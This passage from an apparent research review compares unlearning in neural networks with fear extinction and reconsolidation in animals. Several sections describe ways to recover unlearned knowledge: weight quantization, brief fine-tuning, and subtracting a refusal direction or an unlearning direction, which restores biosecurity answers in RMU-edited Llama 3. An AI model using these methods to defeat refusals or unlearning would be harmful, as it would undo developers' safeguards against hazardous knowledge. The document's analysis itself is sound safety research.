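$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{2^N}.$$

For weights between −0.4 and 0.4, the gap between adjacent quantized values is 0.05 at 4 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.210 to 0.215, both values round to 0.20 and the change is lost. At 8 bits the gap is about 0.003, so the two values round differently and the change remains. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) adds that unlearning methods make many such tiny changes to protect the retain set. If rounding removes most of them, the quantized unlearned model is nearly the same as the quantized original.

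This explanation seems incomplete. A change of 0.005 moves about one weight in ten across a rounding boundary, and each of those weights then changes by 0.05, ten times as much as it did in unlearning. The average change is therefore about the same as before rounding. For the knowledge to return, these fewer, larger changes must not have the same effect as the original ones, perhaps because unlearning relied on many small changes acting together.

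Later methods reduce the problem, mostly by making larger edits to selected weights. *Catastrophic Failure* itself proposed a higher learning rate for the weights that matter most. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) makes bigger changes to selected layers so that more weights cross a rounding boundary. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead looks for weights that can change slightly without undoing the forgetting, and reports that this requires perturbing only about 0.1% of the parameters. *KUDA* (2026), which changes a model's internal representations, showed no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, although 4-bit rounding somewhat reduced the model's general ability.

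If a concept returns when a model's weights are rounded, that is strong evidence that it was only suppressed. Its failure to return is weak evidence of deletion, because a block that makes large changes to a few layers would also survive rounding. Some models may also not be susceptible to this kind of recovery. In Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, the forgotten pictures did not return at any precision down to about 8 bits, where the classifiers stopped working altogether. They suggest that language models are more vulnerable because they have many more weights, each of which changes less.

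### Reminders and fragile blocks

Siddiqui and colleagues call the return of forgotten pictures "spontaneous recovery", but the pictures returned through further training rather than the passage of time, so two other comparisons fit better. If the new training acts as a reminder, like the shock in reinstatement, its content should matter. If it instead wears away a fragile block, as passing weeks seem to do to a rat's extinction memory, almost any training should work.

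Yoon and colleagues' experiment with authors looks like reinstatement, because the questions about other authors restored part of the original situation, the familiar question-and-answer format, without the missing names. Their result with meaningless Latin and the return of guns after training on four photographs of a dog look more like wear. *The Illusion of Unlearning* could be either, since its subjects ranged from golf clubs to piano keyboards.

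The evidence from classifiers is harder to interpret. When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with pictures the model had never seen, the model still recovered the forgotten pictures, though somewhat less, so familiar pictures help but aren't necessary. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* suggests that many methods mainly misalign a model's last-layer features with the classifier that uses them. Any ordinary training might realign the two, which could explain the recovery.

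Rounding a model's weights has no real counterpart in animals, because nobody can lower the precision of all of a rat's synapses. The closest is giving cycloheximide after a short visit to the box, which also weakened the later learning and let the earlier learning reappear. But the drug acted on a memory the rat had just recalled, whereas rounding affects every weight.

Rounding a model's weights may still help to show whether further training revives a concept by reminding the model of it or by damaging the block, because rounding disturbs the weights without teaching the model anything. In language models, rounding can be enough to bring the knowledge back, which suggests that the block is fragile. In the classifiers, rounding was not enough but ordinary training was, so the direction in which training moved the weights probably mattered. A more decisive experiment would fine-tune an erased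 model on dog photographs, measure how far each layer's weights moved, and then move the weights of a fresh copy of the erased model equally far in random directions. If the concept returned in both copies, training on the photographs had revived it only by disrupting the block.

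## What the weights and internal features show

The evidence so far has come from what an animal does or a network produces after a change of cue, input or training. Neuroscientists can also record which neurons are active during extinction and relapse, and anyone with a network's weights can compare them before and after an edit. These measurements might reveal a memory that no prompt or retraining brings back, but it is hard to know which neurons or weights to examine.

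### Extinction cells in the hippocampus

Lacagnina, Brockway and colleagues (2019), in *Distinct hippocampal engrams control extinction and relapse of fear memory*, labelled mouse neurons in the dentate gyrus that were active either while the mice learned to fear a box or during extinction. After extinction, fewer of the fear cells became active in the box, and a second group was active instead. When the fear returned with time, the fear cells were again the more active group, according to *Brain Processes Underlying the Extinction and Reactivation of Fear Memories*, a summary by the US National Institute of Mental Health.

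Lacagnina and colleagues switched these cells on and off with light to test whether they control the fear, which their activity alone doesn't show. Stimulating the fear cells increased fear, and stimulating the extinction cells reduced it and prevented spontaneous recovery. Silencing the extinction cells after extinction brought fear back, and silencing the fear cells weakened spontaneous recovery. The last result matters most here because silencing cells doesn't replace the usual cue, as stimulating them does, so the returning fear must have depended on the original cells.

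Hassell, Arellano Perez and colleagues (2025) found much the same in rats that had learned to fear a tone (*Hippocampal ensembles regulate circuit-induced relapse of extinguished fear*). They made the neurons that were active during learning sensitive to a drug, and giving the drug after extinction brought the fear back. For comparison, they gave an inactive injection to nine rats and the drug to eight rats whose neurons had been labelled during a visit without shocks.

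It is less clear what suppresses the fear cells. Lacagnina and colleagues think the extinction cells do. *Prefrontal-hippocampal interactions supporting the extinction of emotional memories* suggests that the prefrontal cortex may inhibit the fear cells directly, and that the extinction cells may be a by-product of the animal noticing that the place has become safe. Hassell and colleagues' results partly fit both views. Silencing the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that links the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, brings back extinguished fear. Activating the extinction cells counteracted this relapse, so they can suppress fear, though they may not normally do so.

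Zuniga (2024) reports that extinction strongly suppressed *Arc* and *c-Fos*, two genes that mark active neurons, in the fear cells of several parts of the hippocampus, and profoundly changed which other genes those cells expressed. These changes might weaken the memory itself or only make the cells less active.

The corresponding questions for a network are whether the edit changed the weights that stored the concept, whether it added something that counteracts them, and whether the network uses the old weights again when the concept returns.

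### A network small enough to read

Nobody can point to the weights that store "church" in Stable Diffusion. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, therefore studied two-layer networks trained on logical formulas. A short formula of this kind is

$$(x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3 \wedge x_4) \vee (x_5 \wedge x_6 \wedge x_7 \wedge x_8).$$

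Each of the eight inputs is either true or false, $\wedge$ means "and", and $\vee$ means "or". The network should output "yes" when all four inputs in at least one bracket are true. Each bracket is called a clause and represents a concept. The formulas in the experiments had between four and eight clauses.

The first layer has two kinds of neuron. A positive neuron has large weights on the inputs of a clause and pushes the answer towards yes when they are true. Some positive neurons serve several clauses, which can cause false alarms. If a neuron adds the eight inputs of two clauses, two true inputs from each give a total of 4, the same as one complete clause. Negative neurons respond to such scattered inputs and push the answer back towards no. The network therefore contains inhibition before any edit, and an edit could in principle hide a clause by strengthening that inhibition.

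Kodama and colleagues erased clauses in three ways: by gradient ascent, with a task vector, and by distillation, which trains a new network from random weights to copy the old one's answers on data without the erased clause. They chose settings at which the network never recognised the erased clause but still recognised the others. Then they compared each neuron's weights on the clause's inputs before the edit, $u$, and after it, $v$, using the cosine distance

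$$1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. They also fine-tuned the edited networks for up to 60 rounds and recorded when a network again recognised the erased clause in 80% of cases. The table gives the results for formulas whose clauses have no inputs in common.

| Erased by | Distance, positive neurons | Distance, negative neurons | Rounds to recover, trained on the erased clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained on the other clauses only |
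|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.002 | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs failed) |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 0.017 | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% failed) |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0.989 | 17 | all failed | all failed |

After gradient ascent, the network no longer recognised the clause, yet its encoding of the clause had hardly changed. Cosine distance ignores length, so it would also be 0 if the weights had shrunk to a tenth of their size, but Kodama and colleagues' plots show that the edited weights stayed close to the original ones in size as well. The clause also returned in nearly half of these runs after training on the other clauses alone, so the figure of 37 rounds can describe only those runs. This is suppression, and slight changes to the existing weights were enough to produce it without a new set of inhibiting neurons.

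The distance of about 1 after distillation is weaker evidence of deletion than it seems. Two networks that start from different random weights will usually use different neurons for the same clause, so a new network that had learned the erased clause would probably also score about 1 when compared neuron by neuron with the old one. The new network's training is better evidence, because it did not include the clause, and training on the other clauses never produced it.

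We can also calculate savings by treating the distilled network as a naive learner. Savings were $(17-7)/17$, or 59%, after gradient ascent and 41% after the task vector. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the distilled network seems to learn poorly. It failed to learn the erased clause within 60 rounds even when the data included it along with the others. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the new encoding leaves little room for another clause.

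In other formulas, the clauses shared some inputs, as churches and castles share stone walls, and training on the other clauses restored the erased one more easily. When the clause had been erased by gradient ascent, only 17% of runs failed to recover it, and the rest took about 25 rounds. All runs recovered it after erasure with the task vector, in about 6 rounds.

Kodama and colleagues also asked how training on other clauses brings a clause back. Either small random disturbances break a fragile edit, or the training pushes the weights back the way they came. Let $d_0$ be the difference between the original and the erased weights, and $d_f$ the change during fine-tuning. They split $d_f$ into a part $d_f^{\parallel}$ along the line of $d_0$ and a part at right angles to it, and calculated

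$$\frac{\|d_f^{\parallel}\|}{\|d_f\|}.$$

For the erased clause, this fraction was between 0.98 and 1.00 after training on unrelated clauses. The clauses in these experiments had four to eight inputs. If the weights had changed in a random direction, the fraction would average only about 0.42 with four inputs and 0.29 with eight. Random disturbance therefore can't explain the recovery, and the weights moved back along the path of the erasure.

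The weights may have moved back without any influence from the old memory. The inputs of a clause all play the same role, so erasure probably lowers their weights together, and any later training that affects them as a group will move them along the same line. The fraction was also close to 1 for clauses that were never erased. Even so, the result supports the view that ordinary training can undo an edit by moving the weights in a particular direction, and that random changes of the same size might not restore the concept.

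### Stored values in language models

Researchers can't read a language model's weights like those of the logic network, but they can interpret some of them. Much of a model's factual knowledge seems to lie in its MLP blocks (the name is short for multilayer perceptron), which sit between the attention layers. Each block compares the incoming representation with thousands of stored patterns and gives each one a coefficient $m_j$ for how well it matches. Every pattern has a value vector $v_j$, a fixed list of weights, and the output of the block is

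$$o = \sum_j m_j v_j.$$

An edit could change the value vectors, which store the information, or the coefficients, which determine when the model uses it.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for value vectors that belong to a single concept. Multiplying a value vector by the model's output table scores every token and shows which ones the vector makes more likely. For vector 10,513 in layer 20 of Llama 2, the highest-scoring tokens include "Harry", "Hog", "Row", "Herm", "wand" and "magic".

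Llama 2 has 352,256 such vectors. Hong and colleagues discarded 30% with a simple score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector expressed one concept, and checked the best candidates by hand. They then added random noise to each chosen vector and asked the model about the vector's concept and five others. They kept the vector only if the answers about its concept changed a lot and the other answers stayed about the same. About a fifth of the candidates in Llama 2 and a quarter of those in OLMo, an open research model, failed this check. That left 285 vectors, for subjects including Netflix, UFOs and the Olympic Games.

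Hong and colleagues then made the models unlearn these concepts, using methods including gradient ascent and preference-based training. The models stopped giving information about the concepts, but the vectors hardly changed. Some adversarial prompts still brought the information back, and the vectors became more active under those prompts, much as the fear cells did in the mice. When the researchers destroyed a concept's vector directly, the model lost the knowledge and adversarial prompts worked less often.

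The choice of concepts somewhat favours this result. Hong and colleagues chose concepts that each have a single, easily found vector that affects the model's answers, and they acknowledge that many concepts may have no such vector. Still, if a method leaves knowledge in place even when it is this concentrated, there is little reason to expect the method to delete knowledge that is spread more widely.

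A related paper traces where the effect of the edit comes from. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, unlearned ten concepts each in Llama 2 and OLMo, using gradient difference and DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. They then put parts of the original model back into the edited one, five layers at a time, and measured how far its next-token scores returned to the original ones:

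$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{error after restoring the part}}{\text{error of the unlearned model}}.$$

If restoring a part cuts the error from 10 to 2, the recovery is 0.8.

| Part restored from the original model | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, any layers | below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, middle or late layers | above 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
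| Coefficients and attention outputs together | above 0.9 at best |

Restoring the original value vectors did almost nothing to undo the edit. Nearly all of the edit's effect came through the coefficients, especially in the last layers. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning changes how the model retrieves its knowledge but not the knowledge itself.

The high figures for the coefficients are weaker evidence for this conclusion than the low figure for the value vectors. The coefficients came from the original model as it processed the same question. It had already computed the answer by the last layers, so its coefficients carried the answer into the edited model. This is like giving an erased image model a picture that the original model had begun. A model that had lost the fact in its early layers might recover just as well if it kept a general ability to turn late signals into words.

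The answer also depends on what counts as stored knowledge. The coefficients depend on a second table of weights that contains the patterns. If an edit changes that table so that a question about Harry Potter's friends no longer matches the pattern for "Hermione", it has deleted the link between question and answer, even though the value vector survives. The dispute over amnesic mice is similar, since the neurons for the box stayed linked to fear, but the box may no longer have activated them. An unchanged value vector rules out complete deletion, but it doesn't show how much of the link to that vector remains.

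The dependence on coefficients in the last layers may also explain some side effects. Hong and colleagues found with four unlearning methods that the more a model's answers about the erased concept differed from the original model's, the more its answers on unrelated subjects did too. The model uses its last layers for every subject, so a change there is hard to confine to one.

### Neurons that hide the answer

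Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the counterpart of extinction cells: neurons that come to oppose an answer during unlearning. They used versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters and made them unlearn facts about celebrities. If $h_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $P$ the probability of the correct answer, the neuron's influence is

$$A_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial h_i}.$$

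A neuron's influence is roughly how much the probability of the answer would fall if the neuron's activity were zero. If a neuron has an activity of 2 and each extra unit of activity adds 0.05 to the probability, its influence is 0.1. A negative influence means that the neuron lowers the probability of the answer.

Erasing a fact should reduce neurons' positive influence on it, while hiding the fact should leave that influence in place and add negative influence. Yang and colleagues found that, for most unlearning methods, negative influence grew considerably more than positive influence fell. They call the neurons behind this growth "spurious unlearning neurons" and argue that the fact can reappear when later training disturbs them.

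However, this measure depends on the probability of the answer itself. For a given effect on the odds of the answer, the change in probability is proportional to $P(1-P)$, which is 0.09 when $P$ is 0.9 and 0.21 when $P$ is 0.3. If unlearning lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, every neuron whose effect on the odds stayed the same would appear to have more than twice its former influence, in the same direction. Negative influence would then grow without any new inhibition, and positive influence could seem to persist even if the edit had halved its real effect. The size and direction of this distortion depend on the actual probabilities. If they ended up close to zero, the neurons would appear less influential than before.

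As a separate check, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on either 10% of the forgotten facts or 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to them, then tested them on the remaining forgotten facts. All the models scored 0% before retraining. Their own method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference whenever negative influence grows.

| Unlearned with | Llama, after some forgotten facts (%) | Llama, after unrelated instructions (%) | Qwen, after some forgotten facts (%) | Qwen, after unrelated instructions (%) |
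|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 16.7 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 |
| DPO | 31.6 | 15.3 | 47.6 | 36.4 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 18.2 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 14.3 | 42.1 | 23.8 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 13.0 |

Many of these figures are too low to count as recovery. Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning when accuracy on the forget set had fallen to 33%, which appears to be the level of guessing. The starting score of 0% therefore probably comes from testing only the facts that each edited model got wrong. If so, a model that had lost those facts and was guessing after retraining would still get about a third right, and only the higher scores, such as 68.4% for gradient ascent and 52.6% for RMU on Llama, are evidence that facts had survived. The tests also seem small, since 68.4% is 13 out of 19.

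The most useful comparison is between gradient difference and SSIUU, which differ only in SSIUU's penalty on the growth of negative influence. After retraining on some of the forgotten facts, Llama scored 14.8% with the penalty and 48.1% without it, while Qwen scored 4.8% with it and 27.8% without. Llama also kept slightly more of its accuracy on the retain set with the penalty (84.7% against 81.0%). The penalty thus made the facts harder to bring back, as one would expect if the growth in negative influence had been hiding them.

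In the logic networks, slight changes to all the neurons hid a clause, while in these language models particular neurons seem to have gained opposing influence. The two findings are compatible because a neuron can turn from mildly helpful to mildly harmful without its weights changing much, and Yang and colleagues measured influence on the answer, not how far the weights had moved.

### Collapse that training can or cannot reverse

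Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, looked for internal measures that would predict whether forgotten material can come back. They applied six unlearning methods to two language models, Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Some models received a single request to forget a set of texts, and others received up to 100 requests in succession. Afterwards the researchers briefly retrained each model and compared its internal representations at all three stages, using four measures:

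- *PCA similarity* finds the direction in which a layer's representations vary most, and takes the cosine between that direction before and after the edit.
- *PCA shift* is how far the average representation has moved along that direction.
- *Centered kernel alignment* compares the whole arrangement of the representations. It is 1 if the same texts are still close together or far apart as before, and 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated.
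- *Fisher information* is the average squared gradient for each weight, and shows how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight.

The next table shows why accuracy alone is not enough. It gives Yi-6B's accuracy at predicting the next token, in percent, after 100 requests to forget scientific abstracts and computer code. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, was either 0.000005 (small) or 0.00003 (large).

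| Method | Learning rate | Forget set, after unlearning | Forget set, after retraining | Retain set, after unlearning | Retain set, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | small | 0.1 | 80.8 | 0.4 | 65.3 |
| Random labels | large | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Gradient ascent | small | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent | large | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| NPO | small | 51.0 | 82.7 | 52.3 | 65.5 |
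| NPO | large | 37.8 | 57.0 | 37.9 | 45.6 |

After training on random labels, the models with the small and large learning rates both scored almost zero. Brief retraining completely restored the model with the small learning rate but hardly restored the other. Gradient ascent produced the same split, which was visible in the internal measures. Under gentle settings, similarity and alignment stayed near 1 or returned there after retraining, but under harsh settings they fell in many layers and never recovered. Xu and colleagues explain that a small change near the output can ruin the model's predictions while leaving the earlier layers intact, whereas changes spread over many layers accumulate.

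The paper treats a PCA similarity near −1 as a large change, but a direction of greatest variation has no sign, so −1 means that the direction is the same as before. Two other measures, alignment and Fisher information, do not have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

The recovery of the forget set is partly relearning, because the retraining used the forgotten texts. The retain set gives cleaner evidence, because a brief retraining on other texts could hardly have taught the model to predict it from nothing. In the model trained on random labels at the small learning rate, accuracy on the retain set rose from 0.4% to 65.3%. Retraining on the retain set or on unrelated text also restored the representations about equally well.

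But these results provide little evidence about deleting one concept. In the settings with many requests, accuracy on the forget set never collapsed while accuracy on the retain set survived. Where forgetting was permanent, the model could no longer predict any text, and it may have failed to relearn only because it was too damaged to train. Xu and colleagues therefore reserve the term "irreversible forgetting" for a permanent loss confined to the forget set, and call what they observed "irreversible catastrophic forgetting". Low similarity indicates damage, but not whether the model has lost one subject or everything.

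### Is the block a refusal?

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, so these models already have a mechanism for keeping knowledge out of their answers. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's representations, and that the model stops refusing when researchers subtract that direction. An unlearning method might work by triggering the same mechanism. If so, subtracting the refusal direction should bring the knowledge back.

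A 2026 test looked for a refusal direction to remove in six unlearned versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and mostly found none. Only one version, edited with a variant of RMU, had a clean one. Subtracting it lowered the refusal rate from 98% to 0%. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions that the model had unlearned did not rise, and the margin of error excluded a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points, so refusal and unlearning were separate in this model.

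The results from the other five versions do not settle the question. In the ordinary RMU model, subtracting the direction only partly reduced refusals. A model trained to say "I don't know" had stopped refusing harmful requests, so there was no direction to subtract. The remaining three produced text too damaged to interpret.

The same test also subtracted a different direction, the average difference between the original and unlearned models' representations of many texts on the forgotten subject. This raised the RMU model's accuracy from 28.0% to 53.9%, which is 57% of the way back to the original 73.2%. The variant of RMU recovered 61% of its lost accuracy. Subtracting random directions had no such effect. A single direction used for every question can't contain the answers to all of them, so this is good evidence that RMU left much of the knowledge in the weights.

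Accuracy somewhat overstates how well the models recovered. When they wrote out their reasoning, it supported only 40% to 47% of the newly correct choices. But the share was only 60% to 63% even for questions the edited models had answered correctly all along, so much of the incoherence came from the original edit.

### Reading the target from the edit

Comparing an edited model with the original can also reveal which concept the developer erased. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, do this for image and video models without generating a single picture. They subtract the original weights from the edited ones and look for the words to which the difference responds most. In its simplest form, the score for a word $c$ with embedding $x_c$ of length 1 is

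$$\frac{\|\Delta W\,x_c\|^2}{\|\Delta W\|^2},$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change in one table of weights and $\|\Delta W\|^2$ is the sum of its squared entries. If a developer has changed only what the table does with the embedding of "church", then "church" gets a high score and unrelated words get scores near zero. The full method combines many tables, corrects for features that most words share, and keeps adding words until they account for most of the change.

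Deng and colleagues tested the detection method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with twelve erasure methods, including ESD, UCE and STEREO. They counted a result as correct only if it listed every erased object and no others. The results were always correct with one or three erased objects, and with five they were correct for 94% of the models edited with ESD and all of those edited with UCE. The obvious alternative, comparing the pictures that the two models generate for each word, found only 16% of the erased objects when ESD had erased five, even though the researchers supplied the number of erased objects in advance.

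This is a risk for a developer who wants to keep the list of erased concepts private, for example the names of people who asked for removal, but it is not evidence that the concept survives. A method that perfectly deleted churches would also have to change the weights in some way related to churches, and comparing them with the original weights would reveal the erased concept just as well. The comparison also requires the original model, which can draw churches anyway.

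*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports that a simple classifier can detect that a language model has undergone unlearning from its outputs alone, even when the prompts are unrelated to the forgotten subject. Unlearning also leaves traces in the model's intermediate representations. A retrained model has never undergone unlearning, so these traces may be enough to make an unlearned model fail the strictest standard of deletion, even if it retains none of the forgotten knowledge.

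### Information the model can use

The standard objection to evidence from inside a network is that the network may contain information it can't use. For example, a good classifier can recognize a church from the pixels of a photograph, but the photograph can't generate images of churches. Similarly, a classifier trained on a model's representations may detect a concept because of what it learned from its own training examples, or by finding a pattern that doesn't affect the model's output. To show that a trace of the concept matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

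Hong and colleagues did this for the concept vectors. Their noise test shows that the unedited model uses the vectors. In the edited models, adversarial prompts made the vectors more active, and the prompts worked less often once the vectors had been destroyed. Together, these results make it likely that the knowledge was still usable after unlearning. The restoration experiments in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* also measured the output, but the restored coefficients may have supplied the answer.

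Yang and colleagues' influence scores estimate use from gradients, without switching any neuron off. Their penalty on negative influence does intervene, but it acts during unlearning and so changes the whole course of the edit. In the logic networks, fine-tuning on the other clauses showed that the remaining encoding could work again. Xu and colleagues' measures only describe representations, and retraining showed which models could recover. Deng and colleagues and the classifier in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* detected the edit rather than the knowledge, so neither tested use.

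A classifier may also fail to find information that the model can use. When Jang, Hossain and colleagues tested a model edited with RMU on reworded biosecurity questions in 2025, their linear classifier found nothing useful in it. But other researchers subtracted a single direction from the representations of a Zephyr model edited with the same method and recovered some of the knowledge.

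## Attempts to change the original memory in animals and people

Ordinary extinction leaves much of the old memory in place, so some psychologists and neuroscientists have tried to weaken the memory itself. Most of their attempts rely on reconsolidation, the idea that a recalled memory becomes unstable and the brain has to store it again. Preventing this second storage would be the closest equivalent in animals to deleting a concept from a model. Several experiments seem to have done this, but other laboratories have often failed to replicate them, and even the successful experiments may only have suppressed the memory.

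### The reconsolidation hypothesis

In the first hours after a rat learns to fear a tone, its neurons make new proteins that stabilise the changes in their connections. A drug that blocks protein synthesis during those hours can leave the rat with little fear the next day. A day after learning, the memory is stable, so the drug should have no effect by itself. According to the reconsolidation hypothesis, hearing the tone again makes the memory unstable, and for up to about six hours it depends on new proteins once more. Blocking them during that time should weaken the original memory, but blocking them later should have no effect.

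Misanin, Miller and Lewis reported the first evidence for this in 1968. *Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings* describes how they paired a burst of white noise with a shock and then used an electric current to give the rats a seizure. A seizure immediately after the pairing disrupted the memory, but a seizure a day later did so only if the rats heard the noise again just before it.

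Another group tried to repeat this finding a few months later and failed, according to *Electroconvulsive Shock Does Not Impair the Reconsolidation of Cued and Contextual Pavlovian Threat Memory* (Elahi, Hong and Ploski, 2020). Elahi and colleagues gave male and female rats one pairing of tone and shock, then a reminder the next day. They induced a seizure either immediately, half an hour or an hour after the reminder. These rats later froze as much as rats that had no seizure. The result was the same with a shorter reminder and an immediate seizure, which was closer to the 1968 design. It was still not an exact repetition, because Misanin's group had measured fear by how readily thirsty rats drank.

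*Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval* (Nader, Schafe and LeDoux, 2000) revived interest in the idea. The researchers taught rats to fear a tone, played it again as a reminder one or 14 days later, and then infused the amygdala with anisomycin, which blocks protein synthesis. On later tests, these rats had amnesia for the fear. Rats that received the drug without a reminder, or six hours after one, kept their fear. *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* adds that the fear was intact four hours after the reminder and the drug, but weak by 24 hours. This timing fits the hypothesis well, since the memory faded while the brain should have been storing it again.

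If the drug had only prevented new learning, the old fear should have survived. *Memory retrieval, reconsolidation, and extinction* reports that in later work, neither time nor further shocks brought the fear back after such an infusion. This result distinguishes the treatment from ordinary extinction.

The amnesia may still be a failure of retrieval. Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues (2019) note in *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* that a second dose of the drug before the test has restored such memories in animals. The same kind of result led Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio to attribute amnesia after learning to the drugged state.

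### A reminder, a pause, then extinction

Most drugs that block protein synthesis are unsafe for people. In 2009, Marie Monfils and colleagues tried using extinction instead to interfere with the recalled memory, a method now called retrieval-extinction. A day after rats had learned to fear a tone, the researchers played it once without a shock, waited, and then gave the usual long series of tones without shocks. When the pause lasted 10 minutes or an hour, the fear did not return with time, in another room or after new shocks. The fear did return when the pause lasted six hours, as *Memory destabilization is critical for the success of the reactivation–extinction procedure* describes.

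The procedure for retrieval-extinction differs very little from ordinary extinction. In *Preventing the return of fear using reconsolidation updating and methylene blue*, Auchter, Shumake and colleagues (2017) played every rat 19 tones without shocks. One group heard them in a single session. The other heard one tone as a reminder, spent an hour in its home cage, and then heard the remaining 18. The first tone is also an extinction trial, so the main difference is the pause. According to the usual explanation, given in *Neurochemical and molecular mechanisms underlying the retrieval-extinction effect*, the reminder makes the memory unstable and the later tones rewrite it from "shock" to "no shock" instead of adding a competing memory.

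In *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms*, Schiller, Monfils and colleagues (2010) adapted the method for people. Their 65 volunteers saw two coloured squares, one of which came with a mild shock to the wrist on 38% of trials. The researchers measured fear by how much more the volunteers sweated at that square than at the other. The next day, everyone went through extinction. Twenty people saw the dangerous square once ten minutes beforehand, 23 saw it once six hours beforehand, and 22 got no reminder. A day later, the fear had returned in the six-hour and no-reminder groups but not in the ten-minute group.

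About a year later, Schiller and colleagues found 19 of the volunteers and gave them four shocks without the squares. Fear returned in the 11 people from the two comparison groups but not in the eight who had been given the ten-minute pause. With so few people, the difference was borderline statistically significant.

In a second experiment, 18 people learned to fear two squares. They later saw only one of them as a reminder, ten minutes before extinction training with both. After four shocks the next day, they feared only the square that had not been the reminder. This is better evidence because it compares each person's responses to the two squares. If the reminder had only made people calmer or more attentive, it should have reduced their fear of both.

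However, Schiller and colleagues analysed only people who had clearly learned the fear and then lost it during extinction. That restriction is reasonable for this question, but Tom Beckers's laboratory at KU Leuven later reanalysed the data and found that the result depended on which participants the researchers excluded. The laboratory's own preregistered replication found no lasting benefit from the reminder.

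Brain imaging gives the rewriting account some support. In ordinary extinction, the prefrontal cortex inhibits a fear memory that remains largely intact in the amygdala. *Extinction during reconsolidation of threat memory diminishes prefrontal cortex involvement* (2013) reports that retrieval-extinction seems to bypass this circuit. This suggests a different mechanism, but the absence of one known form of inhibition doesn't show that the memory in the amygdala has changed.

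If extinction rewrites the memory, it doesn't do so immediately. In *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction*, rats stopped freezing during retrieval-extinction, but 3.25 hours later they reacted to the tone as if they had never been trained to stop. Rats given ordinary extinction still showed little fear at that point. Fear was also intact after a few hours in the anisomycin experiment, so any weakening of the memory probably happens while the brain stores it again.

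### The replication record

Auchter and colleagues cite ten papers on animals and seven on people that found the effect of retrieval-extinction, and four in which it failed to prevent the return of fear. Two of those four are also cited as finding the effect. In their own experiment with 84 rats, the pause reduced the return of fear after new shocks. They had planned to average freezing over three test tones but analysed only the first, because the effect varied from tone to tone. Gershman and colleagues also list replications in rodents and people, but say it is controversial how generally the method works.

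The number of papers is a poor measure of an effect's size, especially if laboratories are more likely to publish their successes. A meta-analysis by Kredlow, Unger and Otto (2016) found that post-retrieval extinction had a small to moderate advantage over ordinary extinction for fear in people. For fear in animals, where the effect was discovered, the average advantage was small and not statistically significant.

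According to Treanor (2017), the failures led researchers to look for the conditions under which a reminder works, including the length of the reminder, the age and strength of the memory, and how closely the place of recall resembles the place of learning. The evidence on age is fairly consistent. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms* that retrieval-extinction worked in mice on a one-day-old fear but not on a 30-day-old one. This limits its use for people, who usually seek treatment long after a trauma. Age does not rule out every treatment, though, since Nader and colleagues weakened a two-week-old fear by infusing anisomycin.

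Huang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, also found that retrieval-extinction alone did not weaken a 30-day-old fear in mice. It worked when the mice spent five minutes in an unfamiliar arena two hours before the reminder. The fear then did not return after a month, in the original room, or after new shocks. A familiar arena had no effect, nor did an unfamiliar one visited one or four hours before the reminder. The groups had about nine mice each, so this narrow timing window needs replication.

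Another proposed condition is prediction error, meaning that a reminder makes the memory unstable only if it contains a surprise. Cahill, Wood and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The role of prediction error and memory destabilization in extinction of cued-fear* by giving some rats a reminder that included the expected shock. All of them underwent extinction an hour later, along with the other rats in the study. The next day, the rats received one more pairing of signal and shock, and the researchers measured how much fear this brought back.

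Rats given the unsurprising reminder regained less fear than rats without a reminder. To make sure the rats expected the shock, Cahill and colleagues repeated the experiment with about twice as many initial pairings. Both kinds of reminder then reduced the return of fear, with no significant difference between them. In another experiment, the researchers blocked dopamine receptors in the amygdala, which should have kept the memory stable. The reminder reduced the return of fear only in rats that received the drug, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

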